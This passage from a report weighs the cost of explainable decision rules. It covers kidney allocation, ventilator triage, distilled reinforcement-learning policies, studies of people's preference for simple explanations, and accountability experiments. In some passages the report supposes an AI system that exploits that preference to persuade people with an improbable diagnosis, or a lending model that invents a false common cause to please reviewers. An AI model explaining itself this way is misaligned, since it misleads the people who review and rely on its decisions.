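A prediction becomes a decision once the two possible mistakes have costs. Following the list with a kidney that nobody accepts early costs 1, and skipping the list for a kidney that someone would have accepted costs β (beta). If p is the probability of early acceptance:

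Expected cost of following the list = 1 − p

Expected cost of skipping the list = βp

Following the list is therefore the better choice when p is at least 1/(1 + β). The researchers set β to 0.5, so risking the loss of a kidney counts twice as much as needlessly skipping the list, and the threshold is two-thirds. For a kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance, skipping the list is better because its expected penalty is 0.3, compared with 0.4 for following the list, even though someone would probably have accepted the kidney early.

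| Model | Accuracy | Average cost per kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff on a donor-quality score | 0.744 | 0.245 |
| Same score, with the cutoff set by the costs | 0.739 | 0.180 |
| Logistic regression | 0.758 | 0.165 |
| Single decision tree | 0.788 | 0.151 |
| Random forest | 0.801 | 0.140 |
| XGBoost | 0.815 | 0.131 |

XGBoost, the black box, is only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the single tree, but the tree's average cost is about 15% higher. Ranking policies by accuracy can even favor the worse one. The fixed cutoff on the donor-quality score is slightly more accurate than the adjusted one, but its cost is 36% higher because more of its mistakes are high-cost ones.

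### Leaving hard cases to someone else

An organisation can apply simple rules only where they give a clear answer and defer the remaining cases to an expert or a more complex model. Pollack and colleagues built such a system from the single tree and 80 short rules they extracted from the random forest.

For each rule, the researchers counted how many matching kidneys in a separate set were accepted early, and calculated a 99% confidence interval for the true rate. A rule decides a case only if its whole interval lies on one side of two-thirds. For kidneys with a very poor donor score, heavy scarring and damaged blood vessels, the tree's interval runs from 3% to 7%, so the rule is to skip the list. For kidneys with good scores but some scarring, it runs from 49% to 71%, so either action could be right and the tree abstains. If the tree and the extracted rules disagree, or both abstain, the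 system defers the kidney.

The system settled 93.5% of test cases with explicit rules. Its average loss was 9.1% higher than if XGBoost had decided every case, which is equivalent to keeping about 12 more hard-to-place kidneys per thousand on the ordinary list. A stricter version counted a case as settled only if the tree and the extracted rules gave the same clear answer. It settled 79.4% of cases, and its average loss was only 3.1% higher than XGBoost's. About two-thirds of the extra loss therefore came from the 14% of kidneys for which only the tree or only the rules gave a clear answer.

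Deferral cannot remove the whole loss, because a confidence interval describes only the average acceptance rate for a group of kidneys. Suppose a rule covers 1,000 kidneys with an average acceptance rate of 75%. The interval is narrow and lies above two-thirds, so the rule is to follow the list. If half of these kidneys have a 50% chance of acceptance and half have a 100% chance, skipping the list would be better for the first half. A more complex model might detect this difference, but the interval does not show it.

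The test also used XGBoost in place of human experts for the deferred kidneys. The 9.1% loss is therefore for a mixed system in which a black box still makes 6.5% of the decisions. An organisation that had to explain every decision would need people to decide those cases, and the study did not measure how well they would do. XGBoost was right only 70% of the time on the deferred kidneys, compared with 85% on the kidneys for which both sets of rules gave the same clear answer.

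The models were also trained on past acceptances, not on how well patients did after a transplant. If doctors have been wrongly rejecting certain kidneys, a model that predicts every rejection will still score perfectly on this test. Readable rules make such errors easier to find. The researchers had an AI agent based on GPT-6 compare 113 rules with medical studies that it had selected. It recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors for review and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concerned injured kidneys, which recent studies suggest can often do well after transplant. The exercise was exploratory, and doctors have yet to check the recommendations. If some of them are right, though, the comparison with XGBoost leaves out a benefit of readable rules.

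The number of transplants lost by using simple rules is also uncertain. The test kidneys included 2,738 that had been discarded despite acceptable donor scores. The rule-based system would have flagged 1,920 of them for faster placement, and XGBoost would have flagged 2,079. Flagging a kidney does not guarantee a transplant, so the difference of 159 is only a rough guide to the loss.

### Decisions that come in several steps

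Unlike mailing a coupon, rationing ventilators requires doctors to decide repeatedly, as patients improve or get worse. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, studied decisions at three points: when a patient first needs a ventilator, after 48 hours on it and after 120 hours.

The standard way to find the best policy is to work backwards from the last decision. For each possible condition s of a patient, the method picks the action a with the lowest total of present and expected future cost:

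V(s) = minimum over a of [cost of a in s + expected V of the next condition]

Calculating the best policy involves choosing an action for each condition separately, without requiring the choices to follow a simple pattern. The result may therefore be a long table in which patients with similar readings get different treatment because their likely futures differ.

A short decision tree has to group many conditions together and apply one action to the whole group, so the best action depends on who is in the group. In an invented example, a tree cannot distinguish two kinds of patient at 48 hours. Keeping a patient on a ventilator gains 4 points for the first kind but loses 2 for the second, because someone else needed the machine more. Keeping everyone on gains 100 points if there are 50 of each kind, but loses 80 if there are 20 of the first and 80 of the second. The mix depends on who got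 a ventilator in the first place, so the best rule at 48 hours depends on the rule used at the start. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the best policy made of trees may even need to take account of a patient's past conditions and treatment, whereas the present condition is always enough without the restriction to trees.

This creates a problem for anyone who computes the best unrestricted policy and then fits a tree to each step. The early decisions in that policy are best on the assumption that the best later decisions will follow. For example, ventilating a borderline patient may make sense because a detailed check at 48 hours will show whether the treatment is working. If a coarse tree replaces that check, ventilation may no longer be worthwhile, but a tree fitted to the original policy will still recommend it. The researchers' method avoids this by choosing the last tree first,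 calculating the results under that tree, and then choosing the earlier trees to suit it, though it does not guarantee the best possible set of trees.

They tested the method on records of 807 COVID-19 patients on ventilators at hospitals in the Bronx in spring 2020. The hospitals never ran out of ventilators, but 543 of the patients died. The researchers simulated a shortage with only 180 ventilators.

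| Policy | Average number of deaths |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 |
| New York State guidelines | 582.9 |
| Policy made of trees | 574.1 |
| Unrestricted policy | 568.5 |

Restricting the rules to trees led to about six more deaths in this simulation. New York's guidelines were also simple enough to draw as trees, and replacing them with the new trees saved about nine lives. The guidelines, which experts wrote in 2015, before COVID-19, did barely better than first come, first served. Which simple rule was used therefore mattered more than whether the rule was simple. The new trees used only a standard score for organ failure. They denied a ventilator to patients with a score of 11 or more, and withdrew it at later checks from those with 10 or more.

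These figures depend on the assumption that 99% of patients denied a ventilator would die. The results may also be too favourable, because the simulated patients came from the same 807 records that the researchers used to build the policies. The unrestricted policy used only the organ-failure score, so a policy with better information might have saved more lives, which would make the loss from using a simple rule larger. Adding age and other illnesses did not help here, perhaps because it left too few patients in each category to learn from.

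### Policies learned by trial and error

Reinforcement learning offers many more tests, because researchers can run a policy in a simulator as often as they like. They usually train a neural network first and then distil it, training a smaller policy to copy it. In the simplest method, the small policy learns from a record of the network's actions. It often fails after its first few mistakes, because they lead to situations the network never encountered. A better method lets the small policy act and records what the network would have done in each situation that arises.

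*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) compared distilled decision trees with the networks the trees were trained to imitate. Higher scores are better, and scores cannot be compared across tasks.

| Task | Tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 488 | 500 |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | −102 | −101 |
| Simulated swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
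| Landing a spacecraft, engines on or off | 233 | 149 |
| Landing a spacecraft, adjustable thrust | 236 | 262 |
| Simulated walking robot | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| Simulated running robot | 5,023 | 8,898 |

The trees nearly matched the networks on simple control tasks but scored about half as much on walking and running. The tree did better than the network on one of the landing tasks. By definition, the price of explainability can't be negative, so the network was not optimal there. Ringer and Tokic suggest that it had overfitted.

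These trees could have up to 1,024 endpoints, far too many for a person to take in, so Ringer and Tokic also tested trees with branches cut. Six endpoints were enough to keep the pole balanced. For the landing task with adjustable thrust, the full tree earned 90% of the network's score, a version with 126 endpoints earned 62%, and one with 32 earned 78%. Scores varied so much between landings that the 32-endpoint tree may have beaten the 126-endpoint tree by chance, but both did worse than the full tree.

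Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distilling networks into about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny neural networks. The small policies almost always matched the original networks on classic control tasks, but on average they performed worse on simulated robots and Atari games. The type of policy that best balanced simplicity and reward varied by task.

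The number of variables needed to describe a situation best predicted how simple a good policy could be. Some fairly simple policies could win at Pong, which takes 20 variables, and more complex ones did worse. None of the small policies reached the target score in Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 variables. But the researchers measured simplicity by computing time and file size, and did not ask people whether they could follow the policies.

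The measured loss also depends on whether a study reports a score or only whether the score passed a threshold. Kohler and colleagues treat the running robot as solved at 3,000 points. Ringer and Tokic's tree scores 5,023, well above that threshold, but its reward is more than 40% lower than the network's. None of these tasks includes a human partner, who might work better with a robot whose actions are easy to predict.

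A low score can also mean that nobody has found the best simple policy. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) searched directly for the best decision trees with at most three tests before each action. On a benchmark called firewire, an earlier search method reached a normalised score of 0.05 after an hour. The new method did no better from a random start, but reached 0.64 when it started from a rough solution that the older method had found in five minutes. All these trees had the same size limit, so most of the loss in the first result came from poor search rather than simplicity.

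Xiong and colleagues argue against imitation for much the same reason as Zhang. If the best policy is too complex for a small tree, a tree that copies it may use its few questions on details that hardly affect the reward. Direct search can find a different strategy that suits a small tree. In one of their tasks, a tiger chases an antelope that moves at random around a grid. The search produced a tree whose eight rules cover 625 possible positions. When the antelope is near the left wall, for example, the tiger either waits or closes in, depending on the distance between them.

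### Whether the argument from noise applies to actions

Simple prediction models do relatively well when outcomes are noisy, because noise shrinks the differences between models and makes subtle patterns hard to find in limited data. The coupon study fits this explanation, since only 3.6% of customers bought anything that December, which made individual purchases hard to predict even with the best policy.

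The argument gives much less reason to expect simple policies to succeed in the robot simulations, where the same position and motor commands always lead to the same next position. The network can also practise for as long as the researchers' computing budget allows, so a shortage of data need not hide subtle patterns. The trees did poorly on walking and running, as one would expect if noise were the main reason simple policies were competitive.

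But the pole, the hill and the swimming robot involve almost no randomness either, and the trees nearly matched the networks on all three. Kohler and colleagues cite a proof by Yishay Mansour, Michal Moshkovitz and Cynthia Rudin that a small tree can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally. The trees in that proof can combine several coordinates in one question, and Kohler and colleagues object that nobody has shown such trees are easy for people to follow. Even so, the proof shows that a task can have a compact optimal policy without randomness.

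A likely explanation is that some tasks tolerate small errors. A policy that pushes the cart slightly too hard can correct the error a moment later, and scores are capped at 500, so many different policies reach the maximum. The walking robot earns more the faster it moves, with no upper limit, so each small improvement in how it coordinates its joints adds to the score. On this view, simple policies do well wherever many policies are nearly as good as the best one, which can happen because of noise or because the task tolerates small errors.

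This is an inference, because none of these studies varied the randomness in a task while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could test it by adding random pushes to the walking robot and remeasuring the gap between the tree and the network. The gap might shrink, as it does in prediction, because chance would decide more of the score. It might also grow, because the pushes would put the robot in a wider range of positions, and a small tree has few rules to cover them.

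## Why people favour simple explanations

The short trees and one-sentence rules in the last section lost value because researchers limited their size. But when people judge the explanations, the pressure on a decision depends on which explanations they prefer. The argument's second premise is that people favour simple ones. Psychologists have tested this mainly with invented diseases on invented planets, because nobody has existing beliefs about how common those diseases are.

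### Lombrozo's alien diseases

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to imagine they were doctors diagnosing an alien with sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, a Humel infection does the reverse, and nothing else causes either symptom. The students chose the "most satisfying" explanation from a list of single diseases and pairs. When they were told nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone.

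That choice may be sensible. If the three diseases are about equally common, an alien is more likely to have Tritchet's syndrome than to have both of the others. When asked why, 39% of those who chose it said it was more probable, and another 39% said it was enough to account for the symptoms. Only 17% appealed to simplicity.

A second experiment therefore set simplicity against probability, by telling students how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease. The calculation they needed is easier to follow with smaller numbers than Lombrozo used. Suppose Tritchet's syndrome affects 5 aliens, a probability of 0.0067. Morad's disease and the Humel infection affect 75 each, a probability of 0.1, and having one doesn't change the chance of having the other. The probability of having both is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 7.5 aliens. Bayes' rule compares the two explanations once the symptoms are known:

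P(one disease | symptoms) ÷ P(two diseases | symptoms) = [P(symptoms | one) ÷ P(symptoms | two)] × [P(one) ÷ P(two)]

Either explanation guarantees the symptoms, so the first bracket equals 1. The second is 0.0067 ÷ 0.01, or about 0.67, so the two-disease answer is 1.5 times as probable. A doctor who chooses it will be right about 60% of the time (ignoring the very few aliens with all three diseases).

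In the experiment, 144 students each saw one of eight sets of figures. Tritchet's syndrome always affected 50 aliens, while the numbers for the other two diseases varied. The table shows five of the eight groups. Its last two columns show what share of each group would choose a single disease if students split in proportion to the probabilities, first with no preference for simplicity and then with a fourfold advantage for the simple answer.

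| Probability of two diseases, relative to one | Chose one disease | Expected with no preference | Expected with a fourfold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| 1.1 | 89% | 47% | 78% |
| 1.5 | 61% | 40% | 73% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 39% | 9% | 29% |

The students responded to the probabilities, but many more of them chose the simple answer than the probabilities justified. Lombrozo estimated that, as a group, they treated the simple answer as about four times more probable than it was, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 6. In the example with 5 aliens, a fourfold advantage raises the odds for the simple answer from 0.67 to 2.67, so about 73% of students would choose it even though it is less probable. For the group to split evenly, 20 aliens would need both diseases, so the number with each disease would have to rise from 75 to about 122.

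Later summaries present this estimate as a cut-off. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, write that participants rejected the complex answer unless the odds favoured it by at least four to one. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, put the figure at ten to one. Each student saw only one set of figures, so the experiment cannot show where any one student would switch answers. Some chose two diseases when the odds were nearly even, and more than a third chose one when the odds were ten to one against it. The percentages are also rough, because each group had only 18 students. Much the same averages could come from a mild preference shared by everyone or from a mix of students who ignored the figures and students who used them correctly.

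Poor arithmetic does not explain the result well. In a separate problem, 69% of the students correctly worked out a joint probability, but they were hardly more likely than the others to choose the two-disease answer. Seeing the result of the calculation did change people's choices. In another experiment, at odds of 1.5 to 1, Lombrozo told participants that about 73 aliens had both diseases, and only 17% chose the simple answer, compared with 61% without that information. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one had a much weaker effect, with 46% still choosing the simple answer.

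### How the choice distorts memory

In a further experiment, students watched screens of aliens, some of whom tested positive for a disease. The students were not given totals. They chose an explanation for Treda's symptoms and then estimated how common each disease was. The disease that could explain both symptoms had appeared in about 7% of the aliens. When the two-disease explanation was twice as probable as the one-disease explanation, students who chose two diseases estimated 8% on average, and those who chose one estimated 19%. When it was ten times as probable, the averages were 10% and 29%. The second gap could be due to chance on its own, but the two conditions together show a clear difference. Estimates for the other diseases did not differ in this way.

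These students may have chosen the simple answer because they had already misremembered the figures. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), tested this by asking some participants for their estimates before they heard about Treda. Where the evidence did not favour the simple explanation, people who chose it gave more distorted estimates if they had explained the symptoms first. Committing to an explanation therefore seems to change how people remember the evidence. If the same happens to someone who approves an AI system's simple diagnosis, that person may later remember the evidence for it as stronger than it was, and a review that relies on memory could miss the mistake.

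### What people count as simple

In Lombrozo's task, the explanation with fewer causes also left fewer causes unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo separated the number of causes from the number left unexplained. For example, someone who is tired and losing weight might have developed insomnia and a poor appetite independently, or depression might have caused both. The second explanation names three conditions instead of two, but it leaves only the depression unexplained. The researchers measure what they call root simplicity by the number of unexplained causes, with fewer meaning simpler.

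In a version of this choice about aliens, 83% of participants preferred the explanation with three diseases and a single root cause. When the extra disease only lengthened the causal chain, by causing the one disease that produced both symptoms, 44% chose the longer explanation, which is not reliably different from half. That experiment had only 36 participants, but a second experiment with 291 found the same pattern after people had seen how often the diseases occurred together. Participants in the second experiment acted as if the explanation with one root cause had a prior probability of 69%. About half of those recruited failed the reading checks, so these figures describe fairly careful readers.

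In the hospital example at the start of the report, the penalty on an explanation depended on its number of reasons. A system that learned from people's approval would face a different penalty, probably on the number of root causes. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant because of two missed payments and a high card balance. Reviewers might prefer to hear that the applicant had lost a job, which led to both. That explanation has a single root cause, but it is longer and may be false. Pressure from reviewers could therefore lead the system to invent a common cause instead of simplifying the explanation or the decision.

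### Where the preference comes from

On one account, the preference for simple explanations is a reasonable guess. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a plane crash. If each kind of mechanical failure has a probability of one in a thousand, a failed landing system is a thousand times more probable than independent failures of both the wings and an engine. Someone who knows nothing else should bet on the single cause. If this account is right, the preference should disappear once people have the relevant numbers.

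Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, tested this in two studies of 233 adults each. In the first, participants estimated the probabilities themselves. On average, they put the chance of a random alien having the single disease at 33%, and the chance of it having the pair at 23%. They also thought the single disease was more likely to produce the symptoms (81% against 66%). These estimates accounted for only part of participants' preference for the simple explanation. With the estimates held constant, participants still rated it about 28 points higher than the complex one on a 100-point scale, whether they were judging how probable it was or how satisfying.

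The second study gave participants the probabilities. The advantage of simple explanations then fell to 13 points for probability, but only to 24 for satisfaction. Guesswork therefore explains a good part of why simple explanations seem probable, but much less of why they satisfy. The result also limits what can be concluded from Lombrozo's 17%, because her students could compare two totals directly, whereas these participants had to combine two numbers for each explanation. Stating the probabilities seems to remove most of the preference when people can see the answer at a glance, and to leave some of it when they still have to calculate.

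Another account is that favouring simple hypotheses helps prevent overfitting. This gives scientists a good reason to distrust elaborate theories, but it fits the alien task badly because the students already knew which diseases existed and both explanations accounted for the symptoms perfectly. Lombrozo notes that philosophers usually defend simplicity in choices about what kinds of causes exist, and that this defence may not extend to the number of known causes present in one case. People also do not seem to favour simplicity reliably where it would prevent overfitting. Johnson and colleagues report that laypeople tend to choose too complex a curve when fitting scattered points.

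Simple explanations may also be easier to think with. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, identified one shortcut that people take, which is to ignore the causes that an explanation says are absent. Their example is an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, worn gears cause only the first and a winding malfunction causes only the second. Each fault occurs independently in 80% of the clocks. The probabilities of the two explanations are:

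Spring-plugs only = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2%

Gears and winding, but not spring-plugs = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%

The complex explanation is four times as probable because faults are usually present in these clocks, and the simple explanation requires two of them to be absent. Anyone who overlooks the absences will compare 80% with 64% and choose the simple explanation. Participants made this mistake on average, although each explanation stated which faults were absent. Among those whose answers the researchers could classify, 43% favoured the simple explanation both when faults were common and when they were rare. Only 14% switched as the probabilities required.

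The mistake faded when the researchers made absences harder to overlook. In one version, machines that were not in high-power mode were in low-power mode, which still used some electricity, instead of being off. When high-power mode was common, people favoured the counterpart of the complex explanation about as strongly as they favoured the counterpart of the simple one when high-power mode was rare. But both explanations in this version described three machines doing something, so neither was simpler. The result shows that neglected absences matter, but it can't rule out a separate preference for explanations that are easy to process.

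People who prefer simple explanations aren't necessarily being lazy. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that an explanation with one root cause is a compact way to store information for later use. If depression is causing both insomnia and poor appetite, treating the depression may cure both. They found that people favoured the single root cause more when it produced its effects more reliably, even though the observed cases ran two to one against it in every condition. That reliability matters to a doctor deciding what to treat, but it doesn't make the diagnosis more probable.

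### When people prefer complex explanations

Johnson and colleagues argue that people use two opposing rules of thumb: they take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the facts. For example, a cold is common, but it does not often cause both sneezing and a stomach ache. A combination of allergies and a stomach virus is rarer but would explain both symptoms.

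The researchers tested this with invented diseases, using a scale from −5, favouring one disease, to 5, favouring two. Participants thought they were more likely to meet a creature with one disease (an average of −2.2), but that a creature with two was more likely to develop both symptoms (1.4). The second rule should matter more when causes are unreliable, and the preference for simple explanations was weaker in that case. It averaged 3.8 points when diseases always caused their symptoms and 2.5 to 3.0 when they did so only most of the time, although the researchers had chosen the figures so that both explanations fitted almost equally well. Few real causes always produce their effects, so Lombrozo's task probably exaggerates the preference. People also favoured simplicity less for social events than for physical ones.

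The rule about fit is less certain than the rule about prior probability. The participants who thought a single disease was 81% likely to produce the symptoms, and a pair of diseases 66% likely, showed the opposite pattern. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo later reproduced both results and traced the difference partly to wording, which affected whether people thought the symptoms arose independently.

People can prefer complex explanations to simple ones when the question is about the real world. Lim and Oppenheimer describe a 2017 study by Zemla and colleagues in which participants judged answers to questions such as why China's population had not been falling after 35 years of a one-child policy. One answer was that ethnic minorities and rural people were exempt. Another was that people were living longer and wealthier couples could pay the fine. Participants preferred an answer that combined all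 of these reasons.

This conflicts with Lombrozo's finding less directly than it may seem to. Her explanations were alternatives, so accepting one disease left no need for the other two. The reasons about China can all be true at once, so leaving some out makes the answer less complete. Many AI decisions are more like the China case. If a model refuses a loan because of the combined effect of income, existing debt and a short credit history, a person who hears only one of these factors has heard only part of the reason.

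Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. They described a university's good year with either one piece of news or three, and used similar stories about a company, a baseball team and an employee. On a nine-point scale of complexity, people expected a satisfying explanation to rate 5.6 for the detailed versions and 4.95 for the brief ones. Mixing good and bad news also led people to expect more complex explanations, even when the number of details stayed the same, so length was not the only cause.

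The effect is modest and partly reflects elaboration. When people wrote their own explanations, they used about 31 words for the detailed events and 26 for the brief ones, but gave almost the same number of causes, about 1.3. When other participants rated a selection of these explanations, satisfaction rose with complexity for both kinds of event, by 0.52 points for each extra point of complexity on a ten-point scale for detailed events and 0.24 for brief ones. Reviewers like these would not push an AI system towards short explanations.

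### Explanations from AI, and the step from facts to actions

In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Gagan Bansal discussed Lombrozo's results and asked whether an AI system's explanation should persuade people to accept its conclusion, perhaps with a simple but improbable story, or teach them what is most likely true. In the example with 5 aliens, a system that exploited the preference for simplicity would name Tritchet's syndrome. Most students would probably be satisfied, and the diagnosis would be wrong about 60% of the time. A system that corrected the preference would also state how many aliens had both of the other diseases. One such sentence cut the share choosing the simple answer from 61% to 17%, so correction can take little effort when the system has the probabilities and can state them plainly.

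People may care more about whether an AI system's explanation is coherent and relevant to the case than about whether it is simple. If so, a system under pressure to satisfy them could still give a long explanation.

In the experiments with diseases, clocks and universities, participants explained facts, such as why an alien was ill or a clock ran slow. None had to choose a treatment or approve a repair. Lombrozo cautions that simplicity may have a different effect when an explanation is only one step towards a decision, such as which medicine to give.

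A preference for simple explanations of facts can still lead to a worse decision by giving someone a false belief. Suppose each treatment on Zorg cures only the disease it is meant for. Of the aliens with both symptoms, about 40% have Tritchet's syndrome and 60% have the other two diseases. A doctor who accepts the simple diagnosis and treats them all for Tritchet's syndrome will cure about 20 fewer per hundred than one who treats them all for the other two diseases. Better information about the probabilities would prevent this loss.

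The argument about explainable AI also depends on people preferring an action because the reasons for it are simple. In the hospital example, a reviewer may find the one-reason case for treatment A more satisfying and still approve treatment B, which cures more patients, because the explanation is not evidence about which treatment works better. If a reviewer did prefer A, more information would not change that, since the reviewer already knows the cure rates.

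The evidence supports a preference for simple explanations of facts, mainly where a few causes compete and their probabilities are hard to calculate. It gives little direct support for a preference for actions with simple explanations, though people who expect to defend a choice may have separate reasons to pick one that is simple to justify. Researchers could test this directly by showing reviewers pairs of recommendations with known success rates, varying the number of reasons behind each, and recording which ones the reviewers approve. If complexity matching extends to actions, reviewers should accept long explanations most readily in complicated cases, where the best action is also most likely to need one.

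## How having to justify a choice changes the choice

The argument's third premise is that a decision-maker judged on its explanations shifts towards actions that are simple to explain. The oldest evidence comes from experiments that compare people who are told they will have to defend their choices with people who will not have to.

### Choosing the option with the best reasons

People often cannot tell which option they would like most. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that they then pick the one with the best reasons in its favour. He later developed the idea with the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky under the name "reason-based choice". In the standard theory of choice, adding a third beer to a shelf of two cannot make anyone more likely to buy the second. If people choose by reasons, it can, because reasons often compare options, and the third beer may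 supply a new argument for the second.

The attraction effect is an example of how having to justify a choice can change it. Suppose a shop sells a $1.90 six-pack of beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 six-pack rated 75. It then adds a decoy, a $3.10 six-pack also rated 75. The decoy is plainly worse than the $2.80 beer, which has the same rating and a lower price, but not plainly worse than the $1.90 beer. Hardly anyone buys the decoy, yet more people buy the $2.80 beer. If the decoy is instead priced at $2.20 and rated 65, more people buy the $1.90 beer.

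Simonson randomly assigned 372 students to two groups and gave them a questionnaire with 12 choices of this general kind. One group answered anonymously. Students in the other group printed their names and initialled each page. They read that a booklet would list their choices by surname, that the class would evaluate those choices, and that they might have to justify them. The table shows how many students chose each option when the decoy favoured it and when the decoy favoured its rival.

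| Option | Anonymous: decoy helps it | Anonymous: decoy helps rival | Expecting to justify: decoy helps it | Expecting to justify: decoy helps rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 beer | 42% | 26% | 44% | 11% |
| $2.80 beer | 67% | 57% | 87% | 53% |
| Car with smoother ride | 59% | 29% | 65% | 17% |
| Car with better mileage | 69% | 31% | 83% | 34% |

The decoys changed choices in both groups, but on average their effect was about 17 percentage points larger among students who expected to justify their choices. The true effect of justification may be larger, because these students rated their chance of having to justify a choice at only 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.2 in the anonymous group.

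Simonson's explanation is that a trade-off between price and quality is hard to defend to people whose tastes are unknown, while nobody can dispute that one option costs less than another and is just as good. In a separate study, 100 students predicted that options with this advantage would be easier to justify and would attract less criticism. This supports the premise fairly directly, because the advantage over the decoy is a simple reason that has no bearing on the choice between the two serious options.

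The compromise effect is the tendency of more people to choose an option when it is the middle one. In one test, 26% of students chose a calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair when it was the most basic of three, and 48% chose it when it was in the middle. Across five products, being in the middle added an average of 17.5 points to an option's share. Expecting to justify the choice added only another 2.6 points, which could be chance, although it had strengthened the effect significantly in a pilot study of 147 students. Students thought a middle option would attract less criticism but would be no easier to justify, and some described people who always choose the middle as "wishy washy". The option that people choose to avoid criticism may therefore differ from the one they can best justify.

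None of these products was objectively the best, so the experiment cannot show directly that justification led to worse choices, but it does show that choices were inconsistent. Among students who expected to justify themselves, the share choosing the $2.80 beer differed by 34 points depending on the decoy, so at least 34 in every 100 would choose it with one decoy and not with the other. Among anonymous students, the figure was at least 10 in 100. Unless the students whose choice would change had no real preference between the two beers, one of their two choices must be worse for them.

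The loss may often be small, because the decoy seems to matter most when people are nearly undecided. But some of Simonson's students went against preferences they had just stated. In a study where participants thought aloud, one student rated distance to a supermarket at 10 for importance and variety of goods at 4. The student first chose the nearest supermarket, then noticed that one of the two farther ones was closer and better stocked than the other, and switched to it.

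### Answering for the method or for the result

Simonson's students had no results to answer for. In most jobs, an employer can hold people accountable for how they made a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Psychologists had generally favoured process accountability, partly because it encourages people to examine the evidence thoroughly and does not punish them for bad luck.

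*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) challenged this view with three studies. Participants estimated a number from several cues, as a teacher might grade an essay on its reasoning and style. In "elemental" tasks, each cue adds a fixed amount to the answer. In "configural" tasks, the effect of one cue depends on the others. Process accountability consistently produced better judgments than outcome accountability in elemental tasks, but it had no such advantage in configural ones.

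A later experiment by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, gives a clear example of the two kinds of task. Participants learned to estimate how poisonous an imaginary bug was from four features, such as the length of its legs, each scored from 0 to 5. The formulas were:

Elemental: toxicity = 4a + 3b + 2c + d

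Configural: toxicity = (4a + 3b + 2c + d + 2abc + bcd) ÷ 8.5

In the elemental task, one more point on feature a always adds 4 to a bug's toxicity. In the configural task, it adds about 0.5 when features b and c are both 0 and about 6.4 when both are 5, so no single statement about how much feature a matters would be true of every bug.

De Langhe and colleagues attribute their result to the two ways people handle such tasks. One is to work out how much each cue counts and add up the contributions, which works when the cues' effects are additive. People can do this more carefully if they expect to explain themselves. The other is to judge a new case by its resemblance to cases they remember. This works better when cues interact, but it is more or less automatic, so expecting to explain it doesn't improve it.

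The contrast matters for AI because simple models can already represent rules in which inputs just add up. Black-box models are most useful when inputs interact, for instance when a drug helps only patients with a particular combination of age, kidney function and other medicines. De Langhe and colleagues' evidence suggests that asking people to account for their method does not improve judgment on problems of that kind.

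In their own summary, de Langhe and colleagues report only that process accountability had no advantage on configural tasks, which is weaker than showing that justification does harm. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, however, describe the same research as finding that outcome accountability improved performance on those tasks.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested for harm directly. They suspected that people who had to explain their judgments would switch from relying on remembered cases to adding up cues, which is easier to put into words. Such a switch would have reduced accuracy in the configural task. Among participants who did not have to justify their judgments, the average error on a 50-point scale was 5.0 for those who relied on remembered cases and 6.2 for those who added up cues. But the 49 people who had to justify their judgments were about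 as likely to use remembered cases as the 48 who did not, and the analysis favoured no effect on accuracy. In a second experiment with 110 people, justification did not improve accuracy on the elemental task and only made people slightly less confident just after they had explained themselves.

These experiments may have put too little pressure on participants, who justified only 20 of their 250 training judgments, did so after making them, and earned money for accuracy on every judgment. Hoffmann and colleagues compared justification with no special accountability. They also suggest that process accountability may have had an advantage in earlier studies because outcome accountability made people perform worse.

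### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most of these studies lasted about an hour, which gave participants little chance to learn from their results. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) followed 1,850 people for ten months as they forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. There were 137 questions, and forecasters could update their probabilities until each question was settled.

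Everyone in the main experiment took the same training in good forecasting. The researchers then randomly split them into three groups. They told one group that only accuracy counted, another that only method counted, and a third "hybrid" group that both counted equally. Half the method score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and citing sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful each written justification was. An AI system faces similar pressure when its reward depends on what reviewers think of its explanations.

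The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that happens, and so 25% to its not happening, scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The table gives the Brier score of each group's average forecast. For scale, its last column gives the probability a forecaster would have to put on the correct answer to every yes-or-no question to get the same score.

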